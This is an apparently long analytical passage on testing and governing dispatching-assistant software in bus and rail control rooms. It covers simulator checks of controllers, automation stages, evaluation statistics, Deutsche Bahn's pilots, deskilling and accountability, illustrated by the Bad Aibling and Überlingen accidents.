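Reviewers will also disagree. The transit companies in Kopp and colleagues' project had no uniform instructions for many situations, and no fixed rule for weighing a longer journey on a diversion against a cancelled trip. At least two reviewers should judge each case separately, and they need a category for "defensible" decisions. Otherwise they will count differences in style as errors.

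An agency can test dispatchers in a simulator with recommendations it knows are wrong, which lets it calculate the catch rate directly. It can replay a recorded afternoon, including the radio calls, and add faults. The test needs both obvious errors, such as the six-minute hold caused by a missing bus, and ordinary-looking ones, such as the two-minute hold based on a cancelled bus.

If controllers together catch 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, their estimated catch rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. The estimate will also be too high if errors are more common in the test than at work. At one error per 50 recommendations, a simulator test would need 1,000 recommendations to include 20 errors, so most agencies will make errors more frequent and should treat the result as an upper limit on the catch rate at work.

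The Delft experiments suggest that an agency could also test controllers on their own past decisions. The agency records how each controller handles cases without advice. Some weeks later, it mixes those cases with others so that she does not recognise them, and presents her own decisions as the software's recommendations. The share she rejects, among decisions that reviewers had already judged sound, gives the rejection rate to expect when nothing is wrong with the recommendations.

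**Decision times.** A controller who accepts a hold one second after it appears cannot have checked where the buses are. Longer decision times are harder to interpret. Controllers in the 2013 experiment answered faster when the advice matched their own solution, so a quick acceptance may mean that the controller had already chosen the same action. A slow one may mean that a phone call interrupted them. Comparing how long the same person takes over correct and wrong recommendations in the simulator is more informative than an average. Requiring a minimum time before acceptance would achieve little, because people can wait without reading anything.

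Comparing how the service ran after dispatchers accepted recommendations with how it ran after they rejected them gives weak evidence about their judgement, because the two groups of cases differ from the start. Suppose dispatchers mostly reject recommendations that involve a train with a faulty door, because they know it will lose time at every station. Those trains will run late whatever anyone decides, so the rejections will look harmful even if each one was right. Deutsche Bahn's Frankfurt comparison has the same weakness as evidence about the dispatchers' judgement.

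Simulating what would have happened if the controller had answered the other way is a partial remedy, but the simulation must include the door fault and other facts that the software did not have. For minor actions, a randomised trial like the one suggested for the Chicago holds would show whether the software and the controllers together improve the service, but not which of them caused the improvement.

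### Why test cases should stay out of live traffic

An agency could also insert a wrong recommendation into live work and see whether the controller stops it. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The software reveals the test as soon as the screener responds, and the bag can wait until then.

Testing controllers with false recommendations is risky while buses and trains are running. A controller who believes one may call a driver or rearrange other vehicles before she presses "accept", and blocking the false action at that point would not undo what she has already done. If she takes 45 seconds to find the error, she has that much less time for real problems. Afterwards, she may dismiss a strange but correct recommendation as another test.

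The imaginary bus that tests the software every minute does not have these drawbacks, because the screen labels it and nobody has to make a decision about it. To test people, an agency can send a copy of the live data to a training desk and add the errors there. A controller not assigned to the live service then works with the day's real traffic, and nothing she approves can reach a driver.

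## Moving from alerts to approved actions, and when to move back

On a training desk, the software's proposals don't reach drivers or signals. An agency that wants to use them in live service has to decide how much the software may do before a person steps in, and it can decide differently for each kind of action. A control room might let the software announce delays by itself, require approval for a short-turn, and receive only alerts about crowding.

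### Six stages

| Stage | What changes for the controller | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing, because she doesn't see the output | The agency misjudges proposals that nobody has tried |
| Alerts | Messages direct her attention | She stops looking for problems that trigger no alert |
| Recommendation carried out by hand | She judges a proposed action, then calls the driver | She adopts a bad idea she would not have had herself |
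| Action on approval | One press sends the instruction | A slip of the finger takes effect |
| Action unless vetoed | She has to object in time | An action goes ahead although nobody has looked at it |
| Automatic action within limits | She watches results instead of proposals | One fault repeats until somebody notices a pattern |

Each step beyond alerts adds new kinds of error to the existing ones. A controller who approves a hold with one press can still accept a bad recommendation, and she can now also press the wrong button.

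Replacing the radio call with a button saves time, but the call also gives the driver a chance to report a problem. When a controller asks C's driver to wait, the driver can answer that a delivery van is blocking the stop. If the instruction arrives on a cab display instead, the display needs a "can't do it" button so that the driver can still object.

Letting software act without approval affects how large a mistake becomes more than what kind of mistake it is. Suppose a wrong setting makes the software hold every bus at a terminal one minute too long. With 60 departures a day, staff doing a weekly review would find the fault after 420 bad holds, none of them serious enough to prompt a complaint. A controller approving each hold might have noticed on the first morning. An agency that allows automatic holds should therefore check every day whether their number and length are normal.

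### How far each kind of action should go

Four things determine how far an action may move through the stages: the harm if it is wrong, whether staff can reverse it, how much time they have to decide, and whether an independent safety system would prevent the worst outcome. The table applies these to five actions. The last column gives a judgement of the furthest reasonable stage for each action, which an agency would still have to justify through testing.

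| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time to decide | Independent safety system | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger message | People miss a bus or take a worse route | Partly, since a correction misses those who have left | Minutes | None | Automatic for plain facts, approval for advice |
| Two-minute hold | Two minutes' delay for those aboard | Yes, by releasing the bus early | One or two minutes | None, but the driver can refuse | Automatic within limits |
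| Short-turn | Passengers have to get off, and later stops lose a bus | Not once the passengers are off | Several minutes | None | Action on approval |
| Change of train order | Delay that can spread, or unfair treatment of a train company | Until the first train enters the shared track | One to three minutes | Interlocking and train protection prevent a collision | Action on approval |
| Cutting traction power | Trains stop between stations, perhaps in a tunnel | Slowly, because people may be on the track | Seconds in an emergency | Circuit breakers respond to electrical faults only | Alert, with a person cutting the power |

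A passenger message is hard to take back, even though it looks like the safest of the five. If the software wrongly announces that bus D is not coming, some riders will leave before the correction appears. The software can send "Next bus in 12 minutes" automatically if the position data are recent, but "Take the metro instead" needs a controller's approval because the controller may know that the metro platform is already full.

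A safety system justifies more automation only with respect to the harm it prevents. Interlocking makes it acceptable to send an approved train order directly to the signals, but it doesn't check whether the order is a good one, so the table goes no further than actions a person has approved.

Needlessly cutting traction power, the electricity that moves the trains, can leave hundreds of people in a dark tunnel, and some may climb out onto the track, but failing to cut it can kill someone who is already on the track. Circuit breakers act within a fraction of a second after a short circuit, but they don't respond to a person near the rails. Software that detects a person on a camera image should immediately show that image to the controller, who should be able to cut the power without having to approve a proposal first. Restoring power needs its own rule because staff have to confirm that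 the track is clear.

A shortage of time justifies letting a dispatching assistant act automatically only where a mistake would do little harm, as with a short hold. If seconds matter and a mistake could kill someone, the agency needs equipment designed and certified for that purpose rather than a dispatching assistant with added permission to act.

### Tests for moving up

An agency should write down its tests and limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent two years on a system is likely to find reasons to accept any result.

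| Next stage | What the agency should show first |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Forecast probabilities match outcomes in shadow mode, and the number of alerts per controller is manageable |
| Recommendation carried out by hand | Experienced controllers review a sample of hidden proposals and find few harmful ones |
| Action on approval | Controllers catch most known errors in a simulator, and each instruction reaches the right vehicle |
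| Action unless vetoed | Even in the busiest hour, controllers open nearly every proposal before the veto window would close, and harmful proposals are rare |
| Automatic action within limits | Vetoes rarely prevent harm, the limits and the off switch work, and staff can still do the task by hand |

"Rare" needs a number. Suppose controllers have approved 300 holds and reviewers find that none did harm. If the true share of harmful holds is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

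$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if none of n cases was harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, that bound is 1 percent, so the record rules out only higher rates. If the software proposes 200 holds a day, two harmful holds a day would still be compatible with the record. To rule out more than one a week, or one in 1,400, the agency would need 4,200 clean cases, which takes three weeks at that pace.

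One harmful case raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, which is 1.6 percent for 300 cases. The agency would need about 470 cases in total, with no further harm, to get back to 1 percent.

The cases also have to be independent, and holds on one route rarely are. If 300 holds come from 30 peak periods, and a data fault would spoil every hold in a period, the record counts as closer to 30 independent cases than 300, which raises the bound to 10 percent. A record from mild autumn weeks also provides little evidence about performance in snow.

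An agency that reviews only approved proposals can also miss the errors that matter most for the next stage. Suppose the software made 310 proposals, and controllers approved 300 harmless ones and rejected ten harmful ones. Automatic action would have carried out those ten as well, or 3.2 percent of all proposals. Before an agency lets the software act without approval, it has to count the harmful cases among all its proposals, including those that controllers rejected.

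For rare actions, this kind of evidence takes too long to collect. A route with five short-turns a week would need more than a year to reach 300. A metro that cuts traction power 20 times a year would need 15 years, and the software would have changed many times by then. Simulation can supply more cases, but it can't test for problems its designers didn't think to include.

### Testing whether the service improved

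A low rate of harm doesn't show that the software helps. To find out whether it does, agencies usually compare a few weeks before the change with a few weeks after it, as the Chicago pilots did. School holidays, roadworks, weather and staffing can all differ between the two periods. Managers also pay more attention when a tool is introduced, and a supervisor who knows they are watching may do better with any tool.

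The choice of route adds another error. Suppose the average wait on a route varies between five and seven minutes from week to week for no lasting reason. If an agency starts a pilot there after a seven-minute week, waits will probably get shorter even if the software does nothing, because the next week is likely to be closer to the usual six. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes any remedy look more effective than it is when people try it after an unusually bad period.

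Switching the software on and off at random within the same months avoids most of these problems. An agency can take two Mondays, toss a coin to decide which one gets the recommendations, and do the same with pairs of each of the remaining days of the week. Weather and roadworks then affect the days with and without the software about equally. Using the software every Monday, Wednesday and Friday would compare different kinds of days, and staff could move a difficult task to a day that suited them.

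The agency can also randomise shorter periods, such as the morning and afternoon peaks, but the effects of one period may carry over into the next. A bus that the software held at 8:55 is still running with a better gap at 9:10. The agency should leave a break between periods or discard the data from the first half hour of each. Controllers may also learn the software's rule and hold buses by it on days without the software, which makes the software look less useful than it is.

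The number of days matters more than the number of passengers, because everyone travelling on one day shares the same weather and traffic. For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of days needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily average wait and $\delta$ is the improvement the agency wants to detect. If the daily average varies by 0.8 minutes and the agency hopes to save 0.4, it needs 64 days in each group, or half a year of weekdays. If comparing similar weekdays reduces the variation to 0.5 minutes, 25 days in each group are enough. A five-day pilot can show that the equipment works, but it can detect only a very large improvement.

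### Deutsche Bahn's assistant

Deutsche Bahn has taken the stages slowly. It started ADA-PMB in 2020 on part of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, where trains run at similar speeds. It didn't add a line with mixed traffic, between Frankfurt and Hanau, until November 2022. The system still only gives advice, which staff carry out by hand.

The published accounts seem to disagree about how far the system has spread. Trackopedia reports that DB InfraGO "has rolled out" the assistant in four corridor regions. According to BMV's *Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn* (2026), a March report from a task force of the German transport ministry, no AI-based methods are in use for train dispatching outside pilot trials. These statements can both be true, because the "rollout" consists of pilots. The counts also cover different things:

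| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Richta and Deutsch, March 2024 | 4 regions | Berlin, Frankfurt, Stuttgart–Plochingen, Munich S-Bahn |
| Richta, September 2025 | 7 pilots and 3 extensions | The same four regions, plus Löhne–Bad Bentheim, Munich–Lindau and the Kinzig valley line east of Frankfurt |
| Trackopedia, no date | 4 corridor regions | Frankfurt, Stuttgart–Plochingen, Munich–Lindau, lines in North Rhine-Westphalia |
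| BMV, March 2026 | At least 10 pilot lines | Target for 2026 |

The two counts of four cover different regions. Richta's slides mark the extended Berlin pilot as ended, without giving a reason, and Trackopedia no longer lists Berlin. Trackopedia's list now includes North Rhine-Westphalia, possibly because the line from Löhne to Bad Bentheim starts in that state.

Deutsche Bahn has another dispatching assistant, for its own train company. *Product quality and digitalization*, part of Deutsche Bahn's reporting for 2024, places the assistant's pilot on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich S-Bahn networks. Adding those three networks to ADA-PMB's regions would further confuse the count, because the pilot is of a different product.

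The task force expects recommendations to appear in the dispatching system by early 2027, while Trackopedia gives the end of 2027 for full integration, including digital messages to signal setters in place of telephone calls. These dates are consistent if the integration has two parts. The wider rollout is also due to start in early 2027, in steps, with about 10 to 20 sections of line. Before that, DB InfraGO has to provide more computing power and equip signal boxes with wireless connections and a display of the traffic on the line.

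The expected benefit is less certain than the schedule. DB InfraGO's slides from May 2026 list the start of the rollout as a milestone, but their highest estimate of the yearly benefit from 2027 is more than four times the lowest. The task force writes that pilots have already shown an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds in a train's relative position, whereas Richta's slides give 100 seconds as the average. Neither figure comes from a randomised trial. A rollout in steps is a good opportunity for one, because DB could randomly choose which sections go first and compare them with those still waiting.

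The planned acceptance buttons will bring ADA-PMB close to action on approval, but the signal setter will still have to carry out what the dispatcher accepts. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, where no dispatcher watches the traffic, signal setters began using the recommendations directly in 2025. This gave them a new task, but ADA-PMB stayed at the same stage.

### The signal-box autopilot

DB InfraGO has also studied what it calls an autopilot for signal boxes, which would remove the signal setter's manual step. At present, once the dispatcher and the signal setter have agreed on a change, each enters it in a separate system. When signal setters are short of time, they often update only their own, so the dispatching system and any assistant that takes data from it work with old information.

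The autopilot would consist of two programs. One would turn the current timetable and the dispatcher's decisions into a routing plan, which lists the routes the signal box should set for each train and when. The other would check whether the plan was feasible and pass it to the control equipment. The dispatcher would enter a decision once, and the signals would follow without further action by the signal setter. The concept covers only electronic and digital signal boxes, not older mechanical and relay-based ones.

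This would be full action on approval, because the dispatcher's entry would make the change happen. It could become automatic action if a future traffic management system made the decisions. DB is developing such a system and wants the system's decisions to reach the signal boxes as quickly as possible, but the concept leaves open whether a dispatcher would approve each one.

The interlocking would still prevent conflicting routes, but signal setters also do a safety check that existing control systems only partly cover, confirming that a train is allowed on the track ahead. For example, an electric locomotive needs an overhead wire, and a wide load needs enough clearance. The autopilot's checking program would take over this task, so an error in a load's recorded width could get through without anyone reviewing it. The stage for a train-order change should therefore depend on whether the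 trains stay on their planned tracks. Swapping the order of two trains on the same route is a smaller step than sending one of them along a different line.

DB's preliminary project concluded that the autopilot is feasible and useful, but it hasn't yet measured the benefits in detail. Evidence for the traffic management system is also early. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a test by DB's digitalisation programme on a model of the network around Magdeburg. In the test, a section of track suddenly closed, and the software had to reroute 20 to 35 trains over two hours. Combining reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation gave clearly better results than conventional optimisation alone in six of seven scenarios. The combined method took about 10 to 20 seconds, with little increase as the number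 of trains grew.

If both methods were equally good, a given one would win at least six of seven comparisons about 6 percent of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The seventh scenario matters most for automatic action, because a dispatcher could refuse a poor plan, but a connected autopilot with no approval step would carry it out through the signals.

### Software agents for transit agencies

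Transit agencies can already buy a single product that covers several stages. In June 2026, Optibus, which sells planning and scheduling software, launched Optibus Agent. METRO Magazine's *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (2026) reports that staff can ask it questions in ordinary language and that it combines generative AI with the company's optimisation software. For dispatchers, it can locate vehicles, show live performance, suggest responses to disruptions and help them communicate with drivers.

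The company says people keep the final say over schedules, driver assignments and decisions during incidents. Its chief executive, Amos Haggiag, calls the software "a co-pilot, not the captain". A buyer can't tell from this whether the dispatcher passes a suggestion on by radio or sends it to the driver with one click. The buyer should ask which stage each function is at and what happens when nobody responds.

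The performance figures also come from the company. It says agencies using the agent have cut split-shift time by up to 60 percent, which contributed to a 20 percent fall in driver turnover. In a split shift, a driver works both peaks with a long unpaid or partly paid break between them. The 60 percent figure is the best case. Turnover normally takes months to measure, so figures published at the launch must come from early users or from before the product was generally available. The figures also concern scheduling, which planners can check for days before it takes effect, so they are not evidence that the agent gives good advice during a live disruption.

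To get independent evidence, an agency could run a trial that the supplier doesn't control, logging every suggestion and comparing randomly chosen periods with and without the agent. Haggiag himself expects the earliest benefits to be faster internal processes and shorter configuration times. An agency could measure both within weeks, but the results wouldn't help it much in deciding whether to let the software send instructions to drivers.

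### What happens when the automation fails

The main evidence on the risks of moving to more automation comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation improved performance in routine conditions and, less clearly, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect.

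The damage was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In a control room, that is the step from alerts to recommendations. At this step the controller stops working out the solution herself, though an agency may regard recommendations as harmless because a person still approves and carries them out.

Researchers still disagree about whether the effect occurs in real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that it did not appear in a nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, lacked a measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants. A transit agency can't settle that dispute, but it can run the same comparison in its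 own simulator by switching off the recommendations without warning and seeing how well controllers cope.

Automation seems to erode some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Dispatching consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these, so controllers may lose more skill than pilots did.

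More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This before-and-after comparison has the weaknesses described above, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Still, the drop appeared within months among experienced doctors.

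Controllers therefore need regular practice at making decisions without recommendations, as well as at the radio procedure. One way to practise is to choose a hold before seeing the software's proposal. The days without software in a randomised trial also provide this practice in live service at no extra cost, so there is good reason to keep a few of them after the trial ends. Severe disruptions are too rare and too risky to practise on in live service, so staff need a simulator for those. An agency can set the interval between sessions by testing controllers after one, three and six months to see when their results begin to fall.

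Keeping these skills costs money that the automation was supposed to save. Richta writes that dependence on intelligent systems grows as they spread, and that railways have to consider whether to keep a fallback that works without AI, with staff qualified to use it. DB's autopilot concept would let one signal setter cover a larger area. That would save money in normal service, but if the autopilot failed, the same person would have to set routes by hand for an area that several people once covered.

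### When to move back

Moving a function from automatic action back to approval should require less proof than moving it up. An unnecessary two-week return to approval loses the agency some convenience, but passengers suffer the consequences if automatic action wrongly continues. Any controller on duty should therefore be able to move a function back immediately, while moving it up again should require the original tests.

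A software update can make the system behave differently even if the supplier has changed only the arrival predictions. The agency should run a few weeks of recorded traffic through both versions and have reviewers examine every case where the proposals differ. If they differ often, the old version's clean record no longer counts, and the case count for the rule of three restarts at zero. Suppliers of online software can install updates without the agency's involvement, so the contract should require notice, and every log entry should include the version number. For an agent built on a language model, both the notice and the log must also cover changes to the underlying model.

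**New routes or conditions.** A new line has no record, and a long diversion makes the old travel times wrong. The affected route can go back to shadow mode while the others continue as before. A large timetable change may affect every route at once.

Suppose controllers stopped 14 of 20 known errors in last year's simulator test but only 8 this year. Chance could explain the drop, but it is large enough to act on. The agency can return to recommendations that staff carry out by hand, or keep the approval button and send controllers fewer proposals. It can then find out whether the controllers are overloaded, out of practice or too confident in the software.

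When a data feed fails, the software has to stop automatic actions itself as soon as the data fall below the minimum quality, because holding a meeting would take too long. It can resume them once the data are reliable again, since an outage doesn't cast doubt on the earlier tests.

A serious incident or a sudden rise in vetoes should have the same effect as these triggers, even before anyone knows the cause.

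Moving back also creates work, because the controller has to start checking every small hold that the software had been making by itself. The change would probably come during a disruption, when she has the least time. The agency should decide beforehand which proposals to drop, and it may be better to stop minor holds altogether and let buses run to the timetable.

The older method also has to remain usable. The German task force wants digital written orders to become mandatory by December 2026 alongside the existing ways of sending them, so signal setters will still be able to dictate an order. According to DB InfraGO, 48.8 percent of orders were digital in May 2026, so staff still dictated about half of them. Once nearly all orders are digital, few staff will have dictated one recently.

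Controllers also need to see which stage is active, because moving back to approval reverses the effect of not answering. The countdown should therefore show what will happen when it ends, such as "bus C will wait" or "this proposal will lapse".

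## Who is accountable when a recommendation is wrong

When an approved action harms somebody, asking who was responsible can mean asking who decided, who could have prevented the harm, who is legally liable, or who must explain what happened and put it right. An approval gate makes the first question easy to answer, because the log records the approver's name and the time. The answers to the other three are often different people. Unless somebody separates the four questions, the controller can be held responsible in every sense because hers is the only name in the log.

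### A short-turn at the wrong stop

In this invented case, a bus is running late on a winter evening. The software recommends a short-turn at Mill Road, a lit stop with a shelter. The controller approves it with one press while she is on the phone about another bus, and the driver's display reads "End trip at next stop". But the bus's position on her screen is more than four minutes old. The bus has already left Mill Road, and its next stop is Quarry Lane, which has no light and no pavement. Nine passengers get off there. One of them starts walking back to Mill Road, falls into a ditch and breaks her wrist.

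Investigators find several faults. A server problem at the company that supplies the position data delayed its messages, and the company told nobody. The vendor's software measured the age of each position from when it arrived, so it treated the old position as new. The agency had no list of stops unsuitable for short-turns and had not answered two reports from controllers about late positions. The driver could see that the stop was dark, but the agency's rules required drivers to follow an instruction first and query it afterwards.

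| | What they decided | Could they have prevented the harm? | Legal liability | Explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | To approve the short-turn | Only by calling the driver first, since the screen showed no data age | Rarely in person | Gives her account |
| Agency | Which software, rules and wording to use | Yes, with a list of unsafe stops | Usually, as carrier and employer | Answers to the passengers, pays and changes the rules |
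| Vendor | How the software measures data age | Yes, by reading the right timestamp | To the agency by contract, perhaps to the passenger | Corrects the software and warns other customers |
| Data supplier | Nothing about this bus | Yes, by reporting the delay | Mostly to its customer by contract | Explains the fault |
| Driver | To end the trip at Quarry Lane | Yes, by driving on to a safer stop | Rarely in person | Gives his account |

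The controller approved the action, but she was probably the worst placed of the five to prevent the injury. The driver had the best information, but a rule discouraged him from using it. The easiest way to prevent the injury would have been to word the display differently. If it had read "End trip at Mill Road", the driver would have known at once that something was wrong, because he had just left Mill Road.

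Small changes to the facts would change who is at fault. With two quiet minutes and a screen that marked the position as four minutes old, the controller could have stopped the short-turn. If the supplier had put new times on old positions, the vendor's software would have accepted them even with a correct age check.

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a passenger harmed after a dispatcher approves a wrong recommendation would normally claim from the transit agency. The agency can try to recover the money from the software vendor, but contracts often limit this. If a court awards the passenger €60,000 and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €40,000, the agency pays at least €20,000, even if the software caused the whole accident. Responsibility for fixing the problem doesn't depend on fault. For example, the vendor has to warn its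 other customers because nobody else knows who they are.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest the controls of an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little real control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person who takes the blame protects the technology.

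One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room staff shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and relied on a misleading gauge. No indicator in the room showed that a valve that should have been open was closed, and managers had let a recurring filter problem continue. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

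Her argument about certification applies more directly to an approval gate. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, no certificate covers the failure, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. A transit specification can have the same effect. If it requires the software to give the controller 30 seconds to reject a bad proposal, software that proposes a short-turn at Quarry Lane and waits 30 seconds has met the requirement, even if the short-turn is a mistake.

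Elish discusses a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, and she leaves legal liability aside. Her cases show that blame can fall this way, but they don't establish how often it does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

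If a transit agency announces on the first evening that a controller approved the short-turn, before anyone has checked the position data, the public will probably remember her as the cause.

Another of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

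### When the approval step protects a weak tool

Blame can also shift before any accident, when an agency decides to buy the software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. A requirement for human oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, and an agency can use it to justify a tool it could not defend on its own merits. If the tool then does harm, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

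Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, which made it a bad tool to buy however careful the detectives were.

He proposes that an agency justify the tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human check works, and then submit the justification to public review. Requiring a person to press a button does not make a tool acceptable if the agency considers it too unreliable to act alone.

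Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, where an error can stay hidden for years. A bad hold shows up within minutes, and an agency with good records can count how often it happens. But controllers have far less time to consider a hold than judges do to consider a risk score. A public vote on a tool that delays buses by two minutes would be excessive, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. A transit agency can meet it with a simulator test that measures how many known errors its controllers catch.

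### When a named approver adds something

A controller who knows her name will be on a decision has a reason to look at it carefully, and a passenger who complains can get an explanation from someone who considered the case. Both benefits depend on the controller being able to act. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

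| | The controller shares responsibility if | Blaming her would be misplaced if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows that the position is four minutes old | The age does not appear anywhere she can look |
| Time | She has two minutes and no other call | She has 20 seconds during an assault call |
| Authority | She can refuse without a penalty | Managers question every refusal |
| Effect | Her refusal stops the instruction | The driver has already received it |

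Elish's argument applies whenever one of these conditions is missing. Green's can apply even when all four hold on paper, if the agency has never tested whether its controllers catch errors. The controller and the agency can also both be at fault, the controller for a careless approval and the agency for buying the tool.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing. An agency could give ten other controllers the Quarry Lane proposal on the training desk, with the same screen and phone call. If nine approve it, retraining one person will not prevent the next injury. If only one does, it makes sense to look at why this controller missed what her colleagues saw. People who know they are being tested are more alert than usual, so the test tends to make the original decision look worse than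 it was.

The controller should not be the only person named as accountable. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs from overseeing the system's performance over time and its compliance with legal and contractual duties. In the short-turn case, naming only the controller leaves nobody accountable for the two unanswered reports. Somebody should have been responsible for reading controllers' reports about late positions, and somebody else for checking that the software met the agreed limit on data age.

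### Bad Aibling: a convicted signal setter and a missing lock

Two fatal collisions show how investigators and courts divide fault in practice. Neither involved AI.

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line near Bad Aibling in Bavaria. The crash killed 11 people, and a twelfth died two months later, according to the interim report, *Zwischenbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes, 2017). The man on duty was a signal setter, though English-language news reports called him a dispatcher. He had cleared a train to leave Kolbermoor, the next station, and had then apparently forgotten it. When he tried to clear the opposing train at Bad Aibling, the interlocking correctly prevented it. He took this for a fault and twice gave that train a substitute signal, which lets a train pass a stop signal without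 the interlocking's checks.

The final report by Germany's rail accident investigators, Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), attributes the collision to his errors but describes several conditions that made them more likely:

- On a neighbouring stretch of line, the control panel lit up yellow when a train had permission to enter. On this stretch it stayed dark, and the one small light near the controls he was using did not show the direction of travel.
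- In 1984, the railway's head office had called for a direction lock on lines like this one. Staff would have had to press two buttons to change the direction, and an arrow would have shown which way was open. Existing lines had to get the lock only as funds allowed, and this one never did.
- The rulebook explained what to do about a fault but not how to find out whether there was one. The local instructions were wrong or incomplete.
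- When he noticed his mistake, he sent an emergency call to the wrong group, which did not include the train drivers. The investigators concluded that the right call could have prevented the collision, and they recommended merging the two.

On 5 December 2016, a court in Traunstein sentenced the dispatcher in the Bad Aibling train crash to three and a half years in prison for 12 counts of involuntary manslaughter and 85 of negligent bodily harm, according to UPI's *Rail dispatcher imprisoned 3.5 years for deadly Bad Aibling, Germany train crash*. He had been playing a game on his phone. The news site stol.it reported that a prosecutor had spoken early on of a terrible individual failure, and that the defence lawyers accepted his guilt but argued that the trial had not proved that the game caused his errors. The investigators could not determine whether it had.

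The verdict came 21 months before the final report. The signal setter was partly to blame, because he had broken rules he could have followed. But punishing him did not fix the dark panel or the missing arrow. A court could not have convicted the railway, because German criminal law punishes only individuals.

The equipment's refusal is the most useful detail for an approval gate. The equipment was right to refuse, but it didn't show him why, and he had to work out the reason from lights scattered across a large panel. A message such as "Line in use by train 79506 from Kolbermoor" would have made him much less likely to suspect a fault. Software that withholds or blocks an action should show the reason on the same screen.

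A court can weigh a missing safeguard both for and against an employee. Landgericht Heilbronn (1986), a German regional court, gave a locomotive driver a suspended sentence of eight months for negligent killing. The railway had not fitted automatic protection for trains running on the wrong track under a written order. The court held that this had to be taken into account, but also that a driver who alone protects people's lives must take greater care. An agency that removes other checks because "a controller approves everything" may therefore raise the standard of care that a court expects of the controller, although this is a single German ruling from 1986 and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

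### Überlingen: opposite instructions and convicted managers

According to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. The onboard collision avoidance systems issued instructions to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. At about the same time, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

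The crew had a reason to obey the controller, since the Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. The collision-avoidance equipment works only if pilots follow it, but BFU, the German air accident investigator, found that international rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. When a person and an automatic system can give opposite instructions, somebody has to decide in advance which one to follow. International aviation now has a rule for this, and a bus agency needs a similar one for a driver whose cab display reads "leave now" while a field supervisor at the stop tells her to wait.

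The controller was working alone because his colleague was taking a long rest break. Technicians had switched his radar to a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning of aircraft getting too close. They had also turned off the main telephone system, and nobody had told neighbouring control centres. A late flight into another airport drew his attention to a second screen. Extra staff were on duty to support him during the technical work, but nobody had told him. BFU saw no reason to doubt his competence in general.

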